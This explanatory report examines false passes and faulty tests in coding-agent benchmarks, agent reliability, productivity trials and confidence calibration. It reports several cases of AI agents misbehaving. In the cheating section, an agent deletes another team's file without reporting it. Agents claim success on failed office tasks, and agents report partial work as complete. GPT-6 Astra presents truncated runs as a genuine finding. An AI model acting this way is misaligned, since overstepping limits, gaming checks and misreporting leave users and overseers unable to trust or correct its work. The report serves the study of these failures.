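| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 44.6% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |

The stronger models failed fewer tasks, and their accepted patches were slightly more reliable. But the original tests missed a much larger share of their failures. The original tests caught GPT-4o failing on most tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about half as many tasks as GPT-4o, but the tests missed almost two in five of its failures.

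#### Comparison with UTBoost

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system with the same lead author, found far fewer errors. It used GPT-4o to choose where to add new tests and to write them, based on the issue, the original tests and the code. The researchers ran each new test on the gold patch and the agents' patches, and two of them reviewed any difference in the results. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong.

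In one of these tasks, a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, has to handle missing data. The original test removes values from both x and y. IBM's agent wrote a patch that drops missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the original test but crashes when only x has a missing value.

Some of the false passes came from errors in reading the test results, not from weak tests. SWE-bench reads the results from a printed log, and its original program sometimes misread those that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. A corrected program found 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had been counted as successes despite failing a test.

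The SWE-ABS paper compares the two sets of new tests on the same 11,041 patches. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 patches, on 10 tasks, while those of SWE-ABS rejected 2,184, on 251 tasks. GPT-5's first draft of the SWE-ABS tests caught wrong patches on 190 tasks, tracing the code raised this to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches in the second stage raised it to 251. So most of the improvement came from a stronger model that could see the gold patch while it wrote the tests. GPT-5 itself doesn't seem essential, since on a sample of 50 tasks, the open model GLM-4.7 wrote tests that caught wrong patches on 31, the same number as GPT-5.

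#### Errors in the new tests

A stricter test can be unfair. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashes when it displays a certain kind of data. The gold patch happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and one of the new tests checked for that limit, although the issue doesn't require it. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found such tests in 53, and corrected those tests by hand. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2%.

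Some of the remaining rejections are a matter of judgement. One Django task asks for a new way of passing a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches failed the new tests because they don't work when the password is stored as a number instead of text. Yu and colleagues call these patches incorrect, but many developers would never store a password as a number, and Python would raise an error for those who did.

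Wang and colleagues' 11% is lower partly because they counted only patches they were certain were wrong. They also tested three agents, while the SWE-ABS figure covers 30. A reasonable estimate is that between one in ten and one in five accepted patches from 2025 agents are wrong. Both sets of tests may have missed a few more errors.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

Maintainers look for more than correct behaviour when they decide whether to accept (merge) a patch. In an experiment published in March 2026, two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. They applied their normal standards but ignored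 missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any.

The same maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. Their projects had really merged all of these in the past, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in their standards, or change them over time, so the experiment measures the agents against this human baseline:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{raw merge rate}}{68\%}.$$

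An agent's adjusted rate is the share of tasks for which maintainers would merge its patches, divided by the same share for the human patches. If those shares are 34% and 68%, the adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the hidden tests.

On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

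The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 patches. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate of between 42% and 62%. The published margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

#### Functional errors and poor style

The maintainers gave a main reason for most of their rejections. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, and others broke another part of the project. These functional errors are silent failures for anyone who relies on the tests. The maintainers rejected other patches for code quality, for example because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch may still work, so the 24.2-point gap doesn't measure the rate of silent failures.

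The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among the patches that passed. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the newer Claude models.

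The organisers don't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally receive comments and revise the work. Better instructions might also solve many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that usually accompany a patch, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. The experiment covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects and one scaffold. It also found that merge rates improved more slowly than test scores, but this result disappears when the analysis includes only the models that were the best of their time.

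### Tests that reject correct work

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the hidden tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those tasks. OpenAI found far more unfair tests in February 2026 because it reviewed the tasks most likely to have them, the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They judged 59.4% of the tasks faulty, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

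In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. One of these tasks concerns a sympy function that solves equations of the form

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p.$$

According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, which is easy to fix. But the original pull request also fixed two other problems in the function. The hidden tests check all three fixes, so an agent that corrects only the reported problem will fail.

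Neither the 59.4% nor the 16% is an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks are unlikely to be too strict, since o3 kept passing them, but they may well be too weak, which is the fault the SWE-ABS tests are meant to detect. One benchmark can therefore have both too many false passes and too many false failures.

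#### How faulty tests can reverse a ranking

An agent can pass an unfair test if it remembers what the test demands. OpenAI began its contamination probe, for example, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. Suppose one agent solves 90% of the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty and none of the 82 faulty ones. A second agent solves 85% of the 418 but remembers enough to pass 31 of the faulty tasks. The second agent would score higher overall, at about 77% compared with 75%.

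| Agent | Other tasks solved | Faulty tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable, no memory of the tasks | 376 of 418 | 0 of 82 | 75.2% |
| Less capable, remembers some tasks | 355 of 418 | 31 of 82 | 77.2% |

The weaker agent scores higher, so a buyer going by the scores would choose it and find out its real ability only on private code, where it has no solutions to remember. The example is hypothetical, and OpenAI showed evidence of memory for only one of GPT-5.2's 31 tasks. But differences of two points are common at the top of the leaderboard.

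#### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended in place of Verified. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers labeled each suspicious task, which gave a count of 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

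The engineers found some familiar faults, such as tests that are too strict and descriptions that omit a requirement or mislead the agent. They also found tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. They named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Even experienced reviewers evidently find it hard to agree on whether a test suite is thorough enough.

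A model can pass some broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks remain without the broken ones. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but by either count, too few tasks have this as their main fault to explain them all. In the other cases, the model may have guessed the missing requirement from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered it.

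Broken tasks had also made capable agents look weak. When Dan and colleagues repaired or removed most of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of what remained. The size of the effect is uncertain because Opus 5 is newer than the models in OpenAI's audit and the repair may have removed some difficult tasks.

### Cheating on the task

An agent can also obtain a false pass by cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *reward hacking* for cases where a model learns unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training. Taken literally, this would include an honest shortcut such as a Miracle Step, but tests of cheating usually use a narrower definition. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan that counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a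 boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Cheating rates vary widely among current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon across 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same test.

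These rates don't show how many of the wrong SWE-bench patches involved cheating. The agent can't see the hidden tests, so it can't easily write code just to satisfy them unless it remembers them. The "Save as new" patch looks like an ordinary mistake, which a model that never cheats could make.

### Whether unfamiliar tasks caused the errors

A false pass shows that an error went unnoticed, but not that the agent made it because the task was off-distribution. The "Save as new" button belongs to Django, which models know very well, and a human programmer in a hurry could also add a condition without removing the old one. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on test results encourages shallow fixes, which would fit how outcome rewards work, but the SWE-ABS experiment doesn't compare agents with people. The gold patch passes the new tests because GPT-5 based them on it, and another developer's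 fix might have failed some of them.

Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose code is probably less familiar to the models. Scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified. This small difference is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity, because the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had solved, and the tests varied greatly in quality. The new tests caught wrong patches on 49 of the 65 Python tasks but only 2 of the 11 TypeScript tasks.

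The projects in Verified differ almost as much. The new tests caught wrong patches on 82% of the astropy tasks, 44% of the Django tasks and 28% of the scikit-learn tasks. Agents may understand scikit-learn better than astropy, or scikit-learn's developers may have written more thorough tests.

Memorization makes these comparisons even harder to interpret. A model that reproduces the gold patch will pass any test written to accept that patch, however strict. A low rejection rate on a well-known project could therefore mean either that the model reasoned carefully or that it had memorized the fixes.

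Researchers could use Chen and colleagues' disguised repositories to separate these explanations. They could run the SWE-ABS tests on the patches agents wrote for the original and disguised versions of each task. If a larger share of the accepted patches were wrong in the disguised version, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause.

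## Coding agents in everyday software work

Each SWE-bench task starts with a written report about a public Python project, and tests grade the result. At work, a developer may give an agent a one-line request, use names that only colleagues know, and expect it to copy the way the team solved a similar problem last month. The agent then has to work out what the developer wants as well as how to do it, and if it guesses wrong, the code may still run without errors.

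### Real requests from Meta's developers

In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe an automatic method for turning developers' conversations with a coding assistant into benchmark tasks. They used it at Meta to build Harvest, which has 132 tasks from the company's private code. The largest share is in Hack, a language Meta developed from PHP, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin.

Each task pairs a developer's exact message with the code change that Meta then approved. Jha and colleagues remove this change from the current code, give the agent only the message, and run tests that fail without the change. They use the current code because Meta's search tools and compilers eventually stop working with old versions.

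| | SWE-bench Verified | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Issue written for other developers | Message typed to an AI assistant |
| Code | 12 public projects | One company's private codebase |
| Languages | Python | Hack, Python, C++, Kotlin and others |
| Kind of work | Mostly bug fixes | Refactoring and new features most common |
| Number of tasks | 500 | 132 |

In one message, a developer writes that "the power search filter is not working properly" and asks the agent to make it work like the code in another file. In another, a developer asks the agent to "find all the places that anonymizedType is used" and add a new type by following existing examples. Some messages mention internal tools or refer to earlier changes by number without explaining them. A colleague would understand these references, but a model has to find the missing details in the code or the company's tools, or guess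 them.

#### Scores on Harvest and on public benchmarks

Jha and colleagues ran five models three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 58.2% of tasks on average. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a percentage point of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind, with the lower of the two at 42.9%.

*SWE Atlas* reports that leading models were scoring over 80% on SWE-bench Verified at about the same time. With 132 tasks, the margin of error on 58.2% is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the difference. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 51.9% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so private code is not always harder than public code, and the gap between Verified and Harvest may have little to do with unfamiliarity.

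Jha and colleagues tested one possible cause, missing knowledge about the company. Developers at Meta write files that explain coding conventions, the build system and common patterns to agents. In a scaffold with few tools, these files raised the solve rate by 6.4 points. With the files, the agent chose more suitable test commands, and 4 sessions ran out of steps instead of 7. In a scaffold with about three times as many tools, the files did not help and sometimes made results slightly worse. So missing context explains some failures, but an agent with good search tools could find much of that context by itself.

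Most failures on Harvest were probably silent for a user without the tests. At a solve rate of 58%, about 55 of the 132 tasks failed in each run, so the seven sessions that ran out of steps can account for only a small share of the failures. Jha and colleagues don't report how the other failed sessions ended, but most agents in Mehta's experiment nearly always submitted a patch when they failed.

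#### Which requests became tasks

The tests in Harvest can pass an incomplete change or fail one that does everything the developer asked. Half the tasks have only one failing test that the change must make pass, so a narrow patch could succeed. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare. A test could also require a detail that the developer never mentioned. The filters check that a test exercises the changed code, but not that the developer's message contains everything the test requires.

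An earlier version of their method had a more basic fault. It ran each test once without the developer's change and kept the test if it failed. Some tests had failed only because a server timed out or ran out of memory. Those tests later passed even when the agent changed nothing, which inflated the scores. The final version first checks that each test is relevant, then runs it three times and counts only the third result, because the first runs often fail for technical reasons.

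Jha and colleagues started with tens of thousands of code changes and dropped requests that took more than one message, ambiguous requests, changes without suitable tests, and conversations that never led to an accepted change. The remaining tasks are probably clearer than typical requests at Meta, and an AI assistant had already contributed to an accepted solution for each one. A score on Harvest could therefore overestimate how well an agent would do on everything developers ask for.

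Another company's requests may be quite different. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes 56 tasks from a company's private TypeScript code. Bug fixes make up 32 of them, while in Harvest no type of work accounts for more than a quarter. The 56 tasks came from 375 recorded sessions, so this set also leaves out much of the work.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

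A benchmark score is usually an average over single attempts, called pass@1. If an agent attempts each task three times, there are two other ways to count. *Pass@3* is the share of tasks it solves at least once, and *pass^3* is the share it solves all three times. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving task $i$ in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected scores on $N$ tasks are

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i,\qquad \text{pass@3}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^3\right],\qquad \text{pass}^3=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^3.$$

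Two agents with the same average can behave very differently:

| Agent | At least once in three | Average | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

If an agent always solves the same half of its tasks, users can learn which tasks to give it, but retrying the ones it fails never helps. If it instead has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it can eventually solve most of them, but only if someone can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

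The *SWE Atlas* paper reports repeated runs for models from early 2026. Its 284 tasks involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The last column in the table shows the expected result if the agent were equally likely to succeed on every task.

| Model and scaffold | Average | All three times | Expected with equal chances |
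|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 37.4% | 24.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 13.9% | 1.6% |

All six agents' results are far more consistent than the figures in the last column, so much of the variation comes from the tasks. But luck still matters, since a third of GPT-5.4's successful runs and over half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were on tasks that the same agent failed at least once.

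These figures also imply that GPT-5.4 solved between 51% and 72% of the tasks at least once. Its average corresponds to about 130 successes in 300 attempts on 100 tasks. The 29 tasks it always solved account for about 88 of those successes. The other 43 or so came from tasks it solved once or twice, so there were between 21 and 43 such tasks.

On Harvest, most tasks had the same outcome in all three runs. Newer models can be very consistent on well-known technology. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, the unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures and the other two were on one or two tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks every time.

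Rails has been public for two decades, so familiarity may help, but the tasks may also have been easier than those in *SWE Atlas*. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same tests, only a quarter of Claude Fable 5's failed runs touched the files that needed changing. The older models that Kim and colleagues studied on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, usually failed after editing the right functions. Fable 5 failed so rarely that its result is only weak evidence of how a strong model fails on these tests.

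### Current scores on questions and tests

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboards now include newer models, but not yet Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores below are averages with margins of error of 5 to 6 points.

| Model | Questions about code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.2% | 62.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 49.6% |
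| GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 44.4% |

The two leaderboards do not show how often a model solved a task all three times. A model that averages 63% could have solved anywhere from none to 63% of the tasks all three times. If Claude Opus 5 were as consistent as Claude Opus 4.7, it would answer about 44% of the questions correctly every time.

A near-perfect score on one coding benchmark does not carry over to every kind of software work. Claude Opus 5 solves almost all of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but on Senior SWE-Bench, which the data company Snorkel AI (2026) runs, it passes the behavioural tests in 62.1% of single attempts. It still passes them about 40% more often than Claude Opus 4.8 does.

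Part of the difference comes from how strict the grading is. An answer to a *SWE Atlas* question must satisfy every item on a list that experts wrote, with about 12 items on average. If a model had a 96% chance of satisfying each of 12 items, and the items were independent, it would satisfy all of them only

$$0.96^{12}\approx 61\%$$

of the time. A failed answer may therefore be mostly right.

In one task from the *SWE Atlas* paper, the agent has to explain why SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes forwards a reply to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 found that two contacts can share a reply address and that the program takes the first match. It set up a database, created two such contacts, sent four test replies, and showed a message going to the wrong person. But it failed the task because it never tested what happens when no contact matches, a required item on the experts' list.

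GPT-5.4 had access to everything it needed and could run the program, so unfamiliar tools can't explain the omission. It more likely stopped because it had already explained the reported problem. That explanation might satisfy a developer who only wanted to know why replies go astray, but one who planned to rewrite the forwarding code would be missing an important case without any warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a weaker answer to the same question because it read the code without reproducing the problem.

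Writing tests matters for silent failures because agents often test their own patches. Scale grades an agent's tests by running them twice. They must pass on the original code and fail when the code they should be testing is replaced with a stub that does nothing useful. A language model also checks that the tests cover all the cases the experts require. Agents fail this check most often, typically by leaving out a required case. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, fails a third of the tasks, including some refusals that Scale counted as failures.

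Tests also miss many failures in refactoring. The paper reports that every model would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks if only the tests counted. Pass rates are about 15 to 40 points lower on the experts' lists, often because the agent leaves old code behind or finishes only part of the reorganisation. Such code works at first, but a later developer may fix a bug in one copy without knowing there is another.

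### Developer productivity

None of these benchmarks measures what happens when a person works with the agent. METR, the research organisation behind the experiment with project maintainers, ran a randomised trial of this in early 2025. According to details quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

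In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster. Their familiarity with the code may partly explain the slowdown, since someone who already knows where a fix belongs gains less from an agent that has to search for it. The trial measured time and did not count errors in the finished code, so a task with a hidden bug counted as complete.

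The result describes tools that are now old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) gives these estimates for the change in working time:

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

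Both newer estimates suggest AI saved time, but neither rules out that it made no difference. METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks for this reason. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed some of the work AI helps with most, and METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger than its estimates.

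METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took. Some said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so finishing a task faster did not necessarily mean a better result.

According to the follow-up report, Claude Code authors about 4% of all commits (saved code changes) on GitHub. This figure doesn't measure how much of that code the agent wrote unsupervised, because a commit can be in the agent's name whether the developer accepted its first attempt or corrected it five times.

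### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needs judgement. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. However, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the score leaves out some work that AI can already do.

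In November, Hong (2026) tested the two newest models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees either, although the two newest have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Freelance projects show a similar gap, but also fast progress. The Remote Labor Index covers paid work such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index launched. Most of this work isn't programming, so the rate is weak evidence about coding agents in particular.

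#### An experiment with the wrong limit

In one case from Epoch's first round, GPT-6 Astra produced work that looked right but was wrong. Epoch had asked it to run a small experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

The program ran and produced data, so no error message revealed the problem. Suppose a model would normally answer 90% of the questions correctly, and the limit cuts off 22% of its attempts at random. It would then score

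$$0.78\times 90\%\approx 70\%.$$

A reader who saw only the 70% would think the model was much weaker than it is. If the limit mostly cut off long answers to hard questions, the results would also exaggerate how badly the model does on them.

The mistake most likely happened because GPT-6 Astra skipped a check. It could have raised the limit and repeated a few of the failed runs to see whether the models could answer. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause, because testing language models is common work with plenty of public documentation. GPT-6 Astra also had the context it needed, since it had chosen the limit itself and knew that many answers were missing. Human reviewers caught the mistake in this case, but they were experts looking for faults.

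### When agents report success

The workflow company Zapier has measured how often agents wrongly claim to have finished. Its benchmark gives them office tasks that span several apps, such as a customer database and a spreadsheet, and then checks whether the right records have changed. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, in one analysis Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

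These are not coding tasks, and Zapier sells automation itself, but the figures show why a user can't rely on an agent's own report. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports success on all 80, but also on 84% of its 20 failures. The user receives about 97 reports of success, about 17 of them false, and learns of only about three failures from the agent.

Some of the mistakes on Zapier's list fit the idea of a shortcut. Agents assumed that information was in the usual place, such as the customer database, when this company kept it in a spreadsheet. That assumption is reasonable in most companies, and a model can't learn this kind of local exception from public data. In other cases, the agent processed only some of the items on a list and then summarised the work as if it had processed them all. This failure can happen on familiar tasks too, and counting the processed items would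 reveal it.

### Failures that nobody records

Companies can count how many of an agent's changes they later reverse or repair, but that number depends on how carefully they look. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 60 of the wrong ones and accept everything else, so the company merges 940 changes, including 40 wrong ones. If ten of those cause visible trouble, the recorded defect rate is

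$$\frac{10}{940}\approx 1.1\%,$$

while the true rate is 40/940, or 4.3%. A company with worse monitoring might notice only five and record 0.5%. Its agents would look twice as reliable although they made exactly the same mistakes. Reversed changes are also an imperfect sign of defects, because a team may reverse correct code when its plans change.

Task selection can also distort comparisons between agents and human programmers. Some developers in METR's second trial said they chose different kinds of tasks when they could use agents, to suit the agents' strengths. If people keep the difficult work for themselves, agent-written code may have fewer defects than human code even when the agents are less capable. The defect rate of agent-written code could also stay the same or rise as agents improve, if developers give them harder work.

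The same choices make it hard to know how often agents work on unfamiliar tasks. Harvest's code is private, but much of it may still resemble a model's training data if it follows common patterns. A task in a public project may be unfamiliar because it depends on a convention that nobody wrote down. To measure the share of unfamiliar work, researchers would need a record of everything people ask agents to do and a way to compare it with the models' secret training data.

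A company could estimate how many errors it has missed by having engineers closely examine a random sample of merged changes, including ones nobody has complained about. If they checked 200 of the 940 changes and found nine wrong, the true defect rate would probably be between 2% and 8%. To find out whether unfamiliarity caused the errors, they would also have to record how much the agent had to rely on company-specific knowledge for each sampled change.

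## Can the failure be detected when it happens?

Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, the check accepts those 80 and 6 of the 20 wrong answers, so 7% of accepted answers are wrong. On unfamiliar work the same agent might get only 50 right. The check then accepts those 50 and 15 of the 50 wrong answers, so 23% of accepted answers are wrong. Both figures follow from the earlier formula for accepted proofs, where $p$ is the chance that an answer is right and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the check accepts a wrong one.

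If the agent's accuracy $p$ fell from 80% to 50%, the check would have to cut the share of wrong answers it accepts, $\varepsilon$, from 30% to 7.5% to keep wrong answers at 7% of all accepted answers. On unfamiliar work $\varepsilon$ may well rise instead, because whatever caused the agent's error can also cause the check to miss it.

A company that knows $\varepsilon$ can at least notice the problem, because the check accepts 86% of the answers in the first case and 65% in the second. But if $\varepsilon$ has risen to 60% on the unfamiliar work, the acceptance rate falls only from 86% to 80%, which is easy to overlook.

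### Stated confidence

The easiest check is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model read the task and the patched code and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

| Model | Correct patches | Average estimate | Chance that a correct patch got a higher estimate than a wrong one |
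|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |

Estimates are *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. Subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate could bring the averages in the table close to the true rates. The last column, where random guessing would score 50%, would not change, because the patches would stay in the same order. A user deciding which patches to inspect relies on that order.

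On average, the reviewers gave 72% of the wrong patches an estimate of at least 70%. If a company merged every patch with an estimate that high, and this included all the correct patches, about 65% of the merged patches would still be wrong.

Agents that estimated their odds of success before anyone had written a patch ranked the tasks slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The first estimate was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

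Asking Claude to estimate its chance of success in the middle of a run did not help much either. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, which is below its true success rate. The estimate fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

### Calibration on unfamiliar tasks

An agent that always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on work where it is right 80% of the time, but 30 percentage points overconfident on work where it is right half the time. Researchers often measure this mismatch with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. For this agent, the error rises from 0 on the first kind of work to 0.30 on the second, even though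 its stated confidence stays the same.

Real agents can do worse than that. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports errors of 0.24 to 0.66 for GPT-5.1 across five agent benchmarks and three ways of obtaining its confidence. The model was overconfident in every case.

Training on final answers seems to contribute to poor calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised accuracy but left calibration outside the training domain worse than in the original model. Training on well-scaled confidence statements reduced calibration error inside and outside the domain, but the resulting confidence estimates still did not rank answers to unfamiliar problems well. Further training that also rewarded good confidence estimates raised the ranking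 measure used in the table above from 61% to over 71% for four of five methods.

*CALIBER* (2026) reports a similar improvement in models trained to state their confidence on mathematics problems. Their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though some error remained. So calibration training can partly carry over to questions outside the training distribution.

Add-on detectors have had less encouraging results. Some are separate models that assess the answer, and others are *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that both could improve calibration on familiar material, but that the gains did not reliably carry over to code and factual questions from outside the training domain. The activations do contain useful information, however. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large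 Language Models* (2026), models represent their likelihood of being right and the confidence they state along two nearly perpendicular directions in their activations. Part of the overconfidence may therefore arise when the model puts its confidence into words.

Most of these experiments used question answering, where a model gives one short answer. A coding agent has to judge the combined result of dozens of actions, so it may be harder to keep calibrated.

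### Agreement between repeated answers

Another simple check is to run the agent several times and trust the answer if every run agrees. How well this works depends on whether the agent's errors vary between runs. Suppose one agent has a 20% chance of error on every task, independently each time, while another gives the same wrong answer every time on 20% of tasks and always solves the rest. Both score 80%. The first agent gets all five of five runs wrong on only 0.03% of tasks, so if its five answers agree, they are almost certainly right. The second agent's answers agree on every task, and 20% of those unanimous answers are wrong.

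A model that misreads a bug report will often misread it again, because the text and the model's tendencies are the same on every run. Running the model more times can't reveal such an error, as Claude's five attempts at the astropy task showed.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Before work started, Kaddour and colleagues asked three models whether they would succeed. The three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. All three had learned from much the same public code and were too optimistic.

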